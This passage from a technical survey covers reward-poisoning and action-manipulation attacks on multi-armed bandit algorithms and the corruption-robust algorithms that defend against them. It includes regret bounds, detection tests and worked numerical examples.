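A regret guarantee may also fail to cover the harm an attack causes. If two products are equally popular, a seller who tricks the system into showing only their own causes no regret, but the other seller's product is never shown.

### Changing the action instead of the reward

An attacker who cannot change the rewards may still be able to replace the arm the learner chose with another, so that the learner credits a genuine reward to the wrong arm. Liu and Lai (2020) showed how to steer UCB this way in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*.

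If the attacker knew the arms' mean rewards, it would substitute the worst arm whenever the learner chose a non-target arm. All the non-target arms would then seem to give the same rewards as the worst arm, and the target would look best. Without the means, the attacker substitutes the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound, which is the arm's average reward minus its confidence width. This is soon the worst arm in most rounds. Only the attacker can learn this, because the learner doesn't know which arm produced each reward. The attacker must see the learner's choices and the rewards, and know the noise level $\sigma$. Liu and Lai prove that UCB chooses the target in all but about $\log T$ rounds, and that the attacker alters the choice in each of those remaining rounds. In simulations with ten arms, the attack succeeded even though the target was the second-worst arm.

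The attack doesn't work if the target is the worst arm, since every arm the attacker could substitute has at least as high an average reward. Liu and Lai prove that an attacker who alters only about $\log T$ of $T$ rounds cannot keep UCB's plays of the other arms below the order of $T^\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ less than $9/(64K)$, where $K$ is the number of arms. This is a weak safeguard in practice, because with ten arms the limit on $\alpha$ is about 0.014, and $T^\alpha$ is then less than 2 even over ten million rounds.

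### Attacks that have to pass a test

Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB leaves a trace because it doesn't alter the first reward of any arm, then suddenly lowers the averages of the non-target arms. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a test for such sudden changes. After each play of an arm, the learner records the interval from $\hat\mu-\beta(N)$ to $\hat\mu+\beta(N)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the arm's current average. If the arm's rewards all come from one distribution, these intervals should all contain its mean. If the intervals have no point in common, the learner declares an attack. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$.

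In the worked example with a gap of 1, this test detects the attack at the better arm's second play. That arm's first reward is close to 1, and $\beta(1)$ is 0.31, so the first interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. At the second play, the attacker pushes the arm's average below −0.1, so the new interval ends below 0.2 and doesn't overlap the first. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test also detected Jun and colleagues' attack with high probability.

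Wang, Wang and Wang then designed an attack to pass the test. For most arms, the attacker chooses a reduction at the first play and repeats it at every later play, so the rewards look like unaltered draws from a poorer arm. The attacker leaves the learner's very first reward unchanged, because it has seen no other reward and doesn't know how far to lower this one. From then on, it can lower that arm's average by only about $\beta(1)$ without being detected. If the first reward exceeds the target's mean by less than $\beta(1)$, the attack on UCB or ε-greedy succeeds with high probability, and the total change to the rewards is of order $\log T$. With a larger gap, no undetected attack is likely to succeed. In the worked example, a learner that starts with the better arm is almost certainly safe from this attacker. The attacker needs to know the learner's algorithm and the test's setting $\delta$.

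The test doesn't protect every algorithm. Wang, Wang and Wang constructed low-regret learners that choose arms in a way that lets an undetected attack almost always succeed. The test also depends on the attacker not knowing the arms' mean rewards at the start. The oracle attack would pass it, because it lowers all of an arm's rewards by the same amount. When rewards are clicks, an attacker doesn't need to know the means. It can report 0 for every play of the non-target arms from the first round on, and their intervals will always all contain 0. To detect that, the learner would need clean rewards from before the attack began.

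## Bandit algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of corruption

Arm elimination is easy to attack because it permanently drops arms based on a small early sample. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The run lasts $T = 100{,}000$ rounds, and after $n$ plays of each arm the learner drops the one with the lower average if the averages differ by more than $2\sqrt{\log T/n}$. Without interference, the averages differ by about 0.4, so the learner drops the worse arm after about 288 plays of each, with a regret of about 115.

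Now suppose an adversary reports 0 whenever the learner plays the better arm. The averages are then 0 and about 0.5, and the learner drops the better arm as soon as

$$0.5 > 2\sqrt{\frac{\log 100{,}000}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n > \frac{4\times 11.51}{0.25} = 184.2.$$

After 185 plays, the learner eliminates the better arm. By then the adversary has removed about 166 units of reward, and it can stop, because the learner will play the worse arm in all of the remaining 99,630 rounds. Each of those rounds adds 0.4 to the regret, bringing it to nearly 40,000. The adversary doesn't need to see which arm the learner plays, since arm elimination goes through the arms in a fixed order.

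### Wider margins for a known budget

A learner that knows the adversary's budget C can allow for the worst case. If the adversary spends everything on one arm, it shifts that arm's average by at most $C/n$. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add this amount to the margin, which becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then never drops the best arm.

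In the example, suppose C is 167 and the learner adds $2C/n$ to its threshold for dropping an arm. After 185 plays the averages still differ by 0.5, but the threshold is now 2.3, so the learner keeps both arms. The adversary has used up its budget, so true rewards then raise the better arm's average again. The learner drops the worse arm after about 2,000 plays of each, with a regret of about 800.

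The wider margin lets the algorithm play a worse arm up to the order of $C/\Delta$ more times. Each play adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the extra plays add about $C$ per arm. Summed over all $K$ arms, the added regret is of order $KC$. Wang and colleagues prove this bound for both the corruption model and the attack model.

Wider margins increase the learner's regret even when nobody attacks. In the example, the learner would have to play each arm about 1,500 times before dropping the worse one, and its regret would be about 600 instead of 115. It also has to choose C in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary's real budget is larger.

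### Fast and slow learners in parallel

Lykouris and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling at random. Their simpler algorithm still requires knowing C and runs two copies of arm elimination, each with its own averages. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability $1/C$ and the fast copy otherwise. In the corruption model, the adversary must fix its changes before this draw, so on average only about one unit of the corruption reaches the slow copy, which therefore needs only slightly wider margins. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. On clean data, the fast copy eliminates bad arms quickly, and the slow copy runs too rarely to add much regret.

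When C is unknown, the algorithm prepares for every possible size of budget:

1. It creates about $\log_2 T$ copies of arm elimination, called layers. For 100,000 rounds, there are 17.
2. In each round it picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1.
3. The chosen layer plays whichever of its surviving arms it has played least, and updates its own averages.
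4. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop that arm as well.
5. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the algorithm plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

If the adversary's changes add up to 167, layer 8 receives less than one unit on average, because it runs in only one round out of 256. The slower layers receive even less. These layers are reliable even though nobody told the algorithm what C was. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

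$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues state this for corrupted rewards, and the same guarantee holds for true ones. They also show that each arm's term needs to count only the changes to that arm or to the best arm, whichever are larger.

C multiplies the rest of the bound because a reliable layer gathers data slowly. It needs on the order of $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ plays to tell two arms apart, and it gets only about one turn in every C rounds. Until it has enough data, the faster layers may play the wrong arm almost all the time. In the example, even the original margins require 288 plays of each arm, or 576 turns. At one turn in 167 rounds, that takes about 96,000 of the 100,000 rounds. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless in a run of this length, though not in a much longer one. The factor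 K appears because each layer rotates through its arms, so it tests a bad arm only once in K turns.

### BARBAR: forgetting old data and keeping every arm

A learner can also limit the damage by periodically discarding what it has learned. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* notes that if all the corruption comes at the start, restarting arm elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is enough. With these restarts, the learner would lose only about 1,000 under the opening attack, mostly from relearning the same thing each time. But an adversary could wait for the restart at round 65,536 and falsify the next 185 plays of the better arm. The learner would then drop that arm for the remaining 34,000 rounds and lose about 13,700.

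The algorithm that Gupta and colleagues propose, BARBAR, forgets in a similar way but never drops an arm for good. (The name is short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse".) It divides the run into epochs of growing length. When epoch $m$ begins, it has an estimated gap $\Delta_i^{m-1}$ for each arm $i$. All of these estimates start at 1. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each arm it plans $n_i = \lambda/(\Delta_i^{m-1})^2$ plays, where $\lambda = 1024\ln\left(\frac{8K}{\delta}\log_2 T\right)$. The length of the epoch, $N$, is the sum of these numbers.
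2. In each round it draws arm $i$ with probability $n_i/N$.
3. At the end of the epoch it divides each arm's total reward by $n_i$ to get an estimated mean $r_i$.
4. It takes the highest value of $r_i - \Delta_i^{m-1}/16$ as a cautious estimate of the best mean, $r_*$.
5. It sets each new gap to $r_* - r_i$, or to $2^{-m}$ if that is larger.

BARBAR keeps playing arms that look bad, but only rarely. It carries only the estimated gaps into the next epoch, so a false reward directly affects that epoch's choices. In the proof, the false reward's remaining influence shrinks eightfold with each epoch after that.

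With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$KC + \sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right).$$

C is now an added term in the regret bound because a corrupted estimate affects only the next epoch. BARBAR draws its arms at random, so an adversary that corrupts rewards by a total of C in an epoch of $N$ rounds shifts each estimate by only about $2C/N$. This shift can hide a gap of $\Delta$ only if it is about as large as $\Delta$, which requires $N$ to be at most of order $C/\Delta$. In the next epoch, BARBAR may waste a comparable number of plays on the bad arm. Each of these plays adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is of order C per arm. After that, BARBAR's estimates come from clean data again.

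BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in this bound. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and the adversary reports 0 for the good arm throughout an epoch of about C rounds. All arms now look equally good, so BARBAR plans many plays of each. The next epoch is about K times as long as it would otherwise be, and the learner loses about $(K-1)C$ in reward during it.

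### How much regret is unavoidable

When regret is measured in true rewards, no algorithm can avoid losing an amount proportional to the corruption budget C, even if it knows C in advance. Gupta and colleagues' example of two arms with randomly swapped rewards shows this for a budget of about $T/2$. With a smaller budget, the adversary can swap the rewards only in the first $2C$ rounds, and the learner still loses about C.

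The example doesn't work for corrupted rewards, but Lykouris and colleagues prove a lower bound for that case. It applies to algorithms whose regret on clean two-armed problems is at most of order $(\log T)/\Delta$. Such an algorithm plays the worse arm only about $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ times, so it must hardly play that arm during some long stretch of rounds. The adversary makes the better arm look like the worse one until this stretch begins, and then stops. During the stretch, the learner plays the better arm too rarely to correct its estimate. For any exponents $0<a<b<1$, there is a budget C between $T^a$ and $T^b$ with which the adversary can cause regret of order C with constant probability. The bound doesn't apply to Exp3, because its regret on clean data is larger than logarithmic.

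A regret bound measured in true rewards can therefore at best be of order $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i + C$. BARBAR's bound is larger by a factor of $K$ on the $C$ term and by roughly a logarithmic factor on the sum.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, reached this target by starting from the opposite end, with an algorithm for rewards that an adversary sets at will. Tsallis-INF works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. After each round, it divides the loss it observed by the probability with which it had chosen that arm, and adds the result to the arm's running total $L_i$. This correction, called importance weighting, makes up for the rounds in which the learner played something else, so the totals are right on average. The algorithm then plays arm $i$ with probability

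$$w_i = \frac{4}{\left(\eta_t(L_i-x)\right)^2}, \qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

On clean data, a worse arm's total exceeds the best arm's by about $\Delta t$ after $t$ rounds. Leaving out smaller terms, the formula then gives

$$w_i \approx \frac{4}{(4/t)\,\Delta^2t^2} = \frac{1}{\Delta^2 t}.$$

Over the run, this adds up to about $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ plays and a regret of order $(\log T)/\Delta$, as for UCB. The same rule keeps the regret at order $\sqrt{KT}$ when an adversary controls every reward, and the learner doesn't have to know which situation it is in.

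For rewards that are mostly clean, with total corruption C, Zimmert and Seldin's bound is of order

$$\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + \sqrt{C\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}}.$$

The square root is consistent with the seemingly stricter lower bound because the two results measure different things. Zimmert and Seldin compare expected totals in corrupted rewards, so runs in which the learner does better than any fixed arm can offset bad runs. The lower bound for corrupted rewards concerns the regret of individual runs. Measured in true rewards, Tsallis-INF's expected regret can be higher by $2C$, which brings the bound to order $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i + C$, and this is optimal up to constants.

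The proof assumes a single best arm, although Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggested that the algorithm doesn't need this assumption. It also assumes that the adversary acts before the learner draws an arm. An adversary that saw the arm first could save its budget for rounds when the learner drew a low-probability arm, and importance weighting would magnify each of those changes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* explains this effect for a related problem.

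### Removing the factor K from BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues left open whether an algorithm like BARBAR could avoid the factor K. Two papers had achieved this by 2021, according to *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025). *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) does it with BARBAT, a slightly modified version of BARBAR.

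The adversary in the example with K arms did its damage by making the next epoch longer. BARBAT fixes the length of every epoch in advance, at about $K\lambda_m4^{m-1}$ rounds, where $\lambda_m$ plays the role of $\lambda$ and grows slowly. Arms that look bad get their $\lambda_m/\Delta^2$ plays, and the arm that looked best in the previous epoch gets all the remaining ones. No epoch is more than 14/3 times as long as the one before. An adversary that ruins an epoch of C rounds therefore wastes only a few times C rounds in the next, however many arms there are. The expected regret is of order

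$$C+\sum_{\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T\,\log(KT)}{\Delta_i}+\frac{K\log(1/\Delta)\log(K/\Delta)}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ without an index is the smallest gap.

This is still worse than Tsallis-INF on clean data by about a logarithmic factor. However, BARBAT keeps its probabilities constant within an epoch, which makes it easier to adapt to systems that update in batches, as Deezer's carousel does. Hu and Chen give a version for a fixed number of batches, but its bound is much larger when there are few of them. With seven batches in a million rounds, the corruption term grows by a factor of about 4 and the rest of the bound by a factor of about 250. Once the number of batches exceeds about $\log T$, the algorithm is the same as BARBAT.

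Liu and colleagues removed the extra logarithm in a different way, by analyzing SAMBA, an existing algorithm that was not designed to handle corruption. SAMBA stores only the current probability of choosing each arm. When the most likely arm earns a reward, all the other probabilities fall slightly. When another arm earns a reward, its probability rises and the most likely arm's falls. A false reward therefore changes the probabilities once, and later true rewards gradually undo the change.

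SAMBA's regret is of order $K(\log T)/\Delta + C/\Delta$. Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, which is correct for a fixed gap $\Delta$, but the corruption term $C/\Delta$ is ten times $C$ when the gap is 0.1. The guarantee requires some knowledge of the gap, because the step size must be smaller than $\Delta/(\mu^*-\Delta)$.

### Corruption at a fixed rate

These bounds are not very informative under ε-contamination, where C grows in proportion to T. The outcome then depends on how the corruption rate compares with the gap between the arms' means. Suppose an adversary can falsify each reward with probability 5%. By reporting 0 for an arm with mean 0.9, it lowers the apparent mean to 0.855, and by reporting 1 for an arm with mean 0.5, it raises the apparent mean to 0.525. Ordinary arm elimination still finds the better arm. If the means are 0.50 and 0.47, however, the same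 adversary can make them appear to be 0.475 and 0.4965. No algorithm can distinguish this from a clean problem in which the second arm is better, so the learner may lose 0.03 per round forever. Gupta and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of arm elimination in this setting is at most of order $\varepsilon T + \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$.

This reasoning requires rewards between 0 and 1, because a single false reward of unlimited size can shift an average by any amount. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, developed crUCB, a version of UCB that handles unbounded false rewards, with applications in education in mind. crUCB replaces each arm's average with an estimate that extreme values cannot move far.

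One such estimate is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards and averages the rest. Suppose an arm has 20 test scores: 19 genuine ones that average 70 and a false one of −1,000. The ordinary average is 16.5, but without the lowest and highest scores it is close to 70. A false score remains after trimming only if it lies within the range of the genuine ones, where it has little effect on the average.

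If at every moment at most a share ε of each arm's rewards so far is false, and ε is small enough, crUCB's regret in true rewards is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, even against an adversary that knows the past and the future. With ε at 5%, the first 19 rewards of every arm must be genuine, which excludes the attack on arm elimination that falsified the first 185. This condition is also stricter than requiring that each reward have a 5% chance of being false, since an arm would then have a 62% chance of at least one false reward among its first 19. In Niss and Tewari's simulations of short runs, crUCB did better than UCB, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF under some attacks, including some that broke the condition.

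Trimming doesn't help when the rewards are clicks, recorded as 1 or 0. Suppose an arm has fifty 1s and fifty 0s, and an adversary turns ten of the 1s into 0s. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Discarding the ten lowest and ten highest rewards leaves thirty 1s among 80 rewards, an average of 0.375, which is further from the original 0.5.

### Robust Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can protect itself against a limited budget by assuming that the adversary has robbed every arm. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, use a version that describes each arm's mean by a normal distribution. After $k$ plays with observed rewards that add up to $S$, this distribution has

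$$\text{mean } \frac{S+\bar C}{k+1} \quad\text{and variance } \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $\bar C$ is the amount of corruption that the learner wants to tolerate. The learner credits each arm with the whole of $\bar C$, as if the adversary had taken that much from it.

In the opening example, with $\bar C$ set to 167, the better arm's distribution after 185 false zeros is centered on 167/186, or 0.90, which happens to be its true mean. The other arm's distribution is centered on about 1.4 after the same number of plays, so the learner prefers that arm for a while. But the credit counts for less with each play, and after about 415 plays that arm's center has fallen to 0.9. The learner then returns to the better arm and starts to receive true rewards from it.

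Xu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\bar C$ as long as $\bar C$ exceeds the true budget. Their proof allows the adversary to see the chosen arm first, so the bound also holds in the corruption model. The main term grows as $\sqrt T$, much faster than the logarithmic terms of BARBAR and Tsallis-INF.

If the budget is unknown, Xu and colleagues set $\bar C$ to $\sqrt{T\log K/K}$. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, this is about 186 units, just enough to cover the attack in the example. An adversary that falsifies 5% of the rewards could use up to 5,000 units in the same run, so the algorithm has no useful guarantee against that much corruption. Sasnauskas and colleagues later use robust bandit algorithms as baselines for a trained transformer.

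### What the guarantees are worth in a run of ordinary length

The bounds above leave out constants, and BARBAR's are very large. For two arms, 100,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$,

$$\lambda = 1024\ln\left(\frac{16}{0.05}\times 16.6\right) = 1024\times 8.58 \approx 8{,}800.$$

BARBAR plays each arm about 8,800 times in its first epoch. It then sets both arms' estimated gaps to 1/2, the minimum allowed at that point, so it plays each arm about 35,000 times in the second epoch. These two epochs take up 88,000 of the 100,000 rounds. With means of 0.9 and 0.5 and no corruption, the total regret is about 19,100, while choosing arms by coin toss would give 20,000. In a run of 100 million rounds, the same calculation gives a regret of about 150,000, or only 0.0015 per round.

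The theorem for Tsallis-INF comes with explicit constants, and they are small enough to make it useful in the shorter run.

| Algorithm | Regret without corruption | Regret with C = 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm elimination | 115 | 39,900 |
| Arm elimination with margins widened for C = 167 | 600 | 800 |
| BARBAR | 19,100 | about the same |
| BARBAT | 13,800 | about the same |
| Tsallis-INF | at most 203 | at most 834 |

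All figures are in true rewards, for the two-armed example with 100,000 rounds. The first four rows assume that, apart from the corruption, each arm's observed average equals its true mean. The last row gives upper bounds on the expected regret. BARBAR and BARBAT are hard to mislead here mainly because they have barely begun to base their choices on the observed rewards.

In practice, one would run BARBAR with a smaller constant, even though the proof would no longer apply. Liu and colleagues seem to have done this in their simulations, which also lasted 100,000 rounds. With six arms and 3,000 units of corruption in the middle of the run, they report a regret of 2,011 for BARBAR. With the original constant, BARBAR would have played all six arms equally for more than 40,000 rounds, making a regret that low practically impossible.

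| Algorithm | Regret with 6 arms | Regret with 30 arms |
|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 3,534 |
| Two copies of arm elimination, known C | 1,474 | 12,661 |
| BARBAR | 2,011 | 10,696 |
| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 14,644 |
| Online mirror descent | 2,038 | 10,189 |

CBARBAR is one of the 2021 algorithms without the factor K, and online mirror descent is the family to which Tsallis-INF belongs. The ranking doesn't match the theory, since CBARBAR has a better bound than BARBAR but did worse at five of the six arm counts that Liu and colleagues tried. The pair of elimination copies has the worst bound but came second when there were six arms. These tests are also fairly easy, because the adversary followed a schedule that didn't depend on what the learner did. An adversary that watches the learner can do much more damage with far less corruption, as the one in the opening example did with 166 units.

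Mirror descent, which has to solve a small optimization problem in every round, took 1,733 seconds per run in these simulations, compared with 2.3 seconds for SAMBA and less than one second for BARBAR. The solver probably accounts for much of the difference, since Zimmert and Seldin find the one unknown number, $x$, with a few steps of Newton's method, starting from its value in the previous round. In their own experiments on clean data, with average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB and Exp3.

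## When the adversary sees the action before changing the reward

BARBAR, Tsallis-INF and the layered form of arm elimination all rely for protection on a random draw made after the adversary has fixed its changes. In the attack model, the adversary makes its changes after the draw, which removes most of this protection.

In the earlier example with arm means of 0.9 and 0.5, suppose the layered algorithm has reached a point where only a layer that runs in one round out of 256 still keeps the better arm. That layer splits its turns between the two arms, so the algorithm plays the better arm about once in 512 rounds, or 195 times in 100,000. Only those plays can reveal the mistake. An adversary in the corruption model doesn't know when they will come, so to spoil all of them it has to turn every 1 from the better arm into a 0 throughout the run, which takes about 90,000 units of corruption.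 In the attack model, the adversary changes rewards only in the rounds when the learner plays that arm, which takes about 176 units in total. This attack also needs less corruption when it succeeds, because a misled learner plays the better arm less often.

The order of events matters less than how each model measures corruption. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) points out that an adversary that acts second could just as well write a plan beforehand, such as reporting a reward of 0 if the learner plays arm 1 and changing nothing if it plays arm 2. This plan exists before the learner draws an arm, as the corruption model requires. The attack model counts only the change the adversary actually makes, while the corruption model counts the largest change in the plan for each round, whether or not it is used. An adversary whose unused changes don't count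 therefore belongs in the attack model, even if it planned them in advance.

### When the learner knows the budget

Arm elimination with margins widened by $C/n$, which Wang and colleagues call successive elimination with a wider confidence radius (SE-WR), has an added regret of order KC in both the corruption and attack models. In the corruption model, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF have an added regret of only about C for the same budget. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in the attack model, where the added regret is at least of order KC.

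An example with ten arms shows where the factor K comes from. One arm always gives a reward of 1, the other nine always give 0, and the learner doesn't know which arm is the good one. The adversary has 100 units of corruption and uses one to report 0 whenever the learner plays the good arm. The learner therefore sees only zeros until it has played that arm more than 100 times. In the first 500 rounds it can play at most four arms that often, so at least six arms have been played 100 times or fewer. If the good arm is one of these six, the learner has lost at least 400 in reward. When each arm is equally likely to be the good one, the expected loss is therefore at least $0.6\times 400 = 240$ for any strategy, including a randomized one. The same calculation for K arms gives a loss of order KC. In the corruption model, the adversary would have to falsify the good arm's reward in every round,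 so 100 units would last only 100 rounds.

The factor of K disappears if the learner knows how the adversary has divided its budget among the arms. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, states a bound with C in place of KC for an adversary that sees the current action, but the margins in that result use each arm's corruption total. In the ten-armed example, a learner with those totals could identify the good arm before the first play.

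When the learner knows the corruption budget, corruption adds about as much regret if the true rewards don't follow fixed distributions as if they do. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Yang and colleagues (2020) reached regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}+KC\log T$ when an adversary also sets the true rewards, but does so without watching the learner.

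### When the learner doesn't know the budget

If C is unknown, the learner has to guess how wide its margins should be. PE-WR, Wang and colleagues' phased elimination algorithm, changes its guess as the run goes on:

1. It divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and splits the rounds of a phase evenly among the surviving arms.
2. At the end of a phase, it averages each arm's rewards from that phase alone.
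3. It drops any arm that falls too far behind, using a margin widened by $\hat C/n$, where $\hat C$ is the current guess and $n$ the number of plays per arm in the phase.
4. The guess is never more than about $\sqrt{T/K}$. In later phases it is about $T$ divided by the length of the phase, so it halves each time the phase length doubles.

Early phases are short, so one false reward can shift an average a lot, and the algorithm assumes a large budget. The same false reward moves the average only slightly in a long phase, so the algorithm can assume a smaller one.

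The regret has two parts. Where the guess is at least as large as the true budget, the best arm survives with high probability, and the wide margins cost at most about $K\hat C$ per phase. With $\hat C$ capped at $\sqrt{T/K}$, this is at most $\sqrt{KT}$. Where the guess is smaller than C, the adversary can get the best arm dropped, but by then the phase is longer than $T/C$ rounds. Each arm gets at least $T/(KC)$ plays in it, and C units shift an average by at most

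$$C\cdot\frac{KC}{T}=\frac{KC^2}{T}.$$

An arm that displaces the best one can therefore be worse by at most about this amount. Even if the learner plays it for all T rounds, the loss is of order $KC^2$. The total regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{KT}+KC^2)$, where $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors.

For two arms and a million rounds, a budget of 20 units adds about 800 to the regret bound. A budget of 100 adds about 20,000, compared with 200 for a learner that knew the budget in advance. At 707 units the bound reaches a million, which guarantees nothing. An adversary can therefore make the bound useless by falsifying fewer than one reward in a thousand.

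### Fast learning makes the attack cheap

The square in $KC^2$ follows from a limit on every learner that doesn't know the budget. Suppose a learner guarantees expected regret of at most $R_T$ on every clean problem with two arms. In one such problem, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0 and arm 2 gives a mean reward of 0.5. Each play of arm 1 adds 0.5 to the regret, so the learner plays it at most $2R_T$ times on average.

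Now let the true means be 0.9 and 0.5, and let the adversary report 0 whenever the learner plays arm 1. The learner sees exactly what it would see in the first problem, so it behaves in the same way, whether or not it randomizes. On average,

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;0.4\,(T-2R_T), \qquad \text{corruption}\;\le\;0.9\times 2R_T=1.8R_T.$$

Wang and colleagues prove in general that if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the attack causes linear regret with a budget of order $R_T$. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the same attack for $K$ arms and a learner with logarithmic regret. In that case the attack needs a budget of at most order $(K-1)(\log T)/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the arm that the adversary promotes. Ma and Zhou used the same reasoning against Exp3.

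These amounts of corruption are averages, and the total could be higher if the learner happens to play arm 1 unusually often. But the total reaches twice its average with probability at most one half, so an adversary with a hard limit of $3.6R_T$ can still continue the attack for the whole run with probability at least one half, and the regret remains linear.

The less regret a learner has without an adversary, the less corruption an adversary needs to make its regret proportional to the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Ignoring constants, a learner with logarithmic regret has about 986 fewer units of regret on clean data than one with $\sqrt T$ regret, but an adversary can force linear regret on it with about 14 units of corruption instead of 1,000.

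| Regret on clean data | Value at T = 1,000,000, and order of the budget that causes linear regret | Smallest power of C possible in a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $\log T$ | 14 | no fixed power is enough |
| $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 2 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| $T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 | 1.33 |

The last column follows from the second. If a learner guarantees regret of order $T^\alpha + C^\beta$, an adversary with a budget $C$ of order $T^\alpha$ can cause regret of order $T$. The guarantee can hold only if $T^{\alpha\beta}$ is at least of order $T$, so $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. PE-WR has $\alpha=1/2$ and $\beta=2$, so its dependence on $C$ cannot improve without more regret on clean data.

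This trade-off depends on the adversary seeing the action first. BARBAR's regret on clean data is only about $(\log T)^2$, yet an adversary that must commit before the learner draws its action needs a budget of at least order $T/K$ to cause linear regret. SE-WR avoids the limit only by accepting more regret on clean data. A learner set for a budget of $C$ uses wide margins even when nobody attacks, which adds a term $KC$ to its regret.

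For UCB with rewards between 0 and 1, the low-corruption attack uses nearly the least corruption possible. Rangi and colleagues prove that in a long enough run UCB plays every arm at least $\log(T/2)$ times, whatever rewards it receives. Over a million rounds that is at least 13 plays. If the total corruption grows more slowly than $\log T$, it can barely change an average over so many plays, and UCB's regret stays sublinear. If false rewards can be of any size, as in Jun and colleagues' attack, the corruption needed against UCB falls to about $\sqrt{\log T}$. Zuo (2020) proves in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that attacking ε-greedy still requires corruption of at least order $\Delta\log T$, because its random exploration keeps returning to the better arm. So randomizing still helps a little in the attack model, raising the required corruption by a factor of only about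 $\sqrt{\log T}$.

The argument requires the falsified rewards to look like a problem for which the learner's guarantee holds, and an adversary can't always arrange that. In a plain bandit it always can, because each arm's mean can take any value. In problems with states where rewards depend on shared features, the rewards for different actions constrain one another. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that in some of these problems, no attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than T can impose the adversary's chosen behavior.

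### Checking a few rewards at a trusted source

A learner can also get around the limit by obtaining some rewards that the adversary cannot change. Rangi and colleagues let the learner read the true reward in any round it chooses, through a secure channel or an audit. Each check uses resources, so it matters how many the learner needs.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC ("explore then commit"), checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with probability at least $1-1/T$. It then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback, so falsifying later rewards has no effect. The expected number of checks is of order $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i^2$. The regret is of order $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i$, the same order as a good algorithm achieves on clean data.

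Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the learner uses the elimination rule from the previous section over 100,000 rounds. It needs about 288 checked plays of each arm, or 576 in total, and its regret is about 115 even if the adversary controls every unchecked reward. The number of checks rises steeply as the gap between the means shrinks. A gap of 0.1 requires about 9,200 checks in total, and a gap of 0.04 requires about 57,600, more than half of the run. A learner that ignores feedback also would not notice if the arms really changed.

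Secure-ETC also has a small chance of never finishing its exploration. Secure-UCB mixes checked and unchecked plays and achieves regret and a number of checks of the same order, provided the run is long enough. Rangi and colleagues prove that any learner needs order $\log T$ checks to achieve logarithmic regret against every attack.

What if the learner can afford only B checks? With $B/K$ clean rewards per arm, it can't distinguish means that differ by less than about $\sqrt{K/B}$. An adversary with no limit can make all other rewards useless, so in the worst case the regret is at least of order

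$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{B}}.$$

With two arms and a million rounds, regret is about 100,000 with 200 checks and about 10,000 with 20,000 checks, ignoring constants. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the lowest possible total of regret and checks is of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000. These regret figures assume that the gap between the arms is just too small to detect. With a larger gap, the learner does as well as in the example above.

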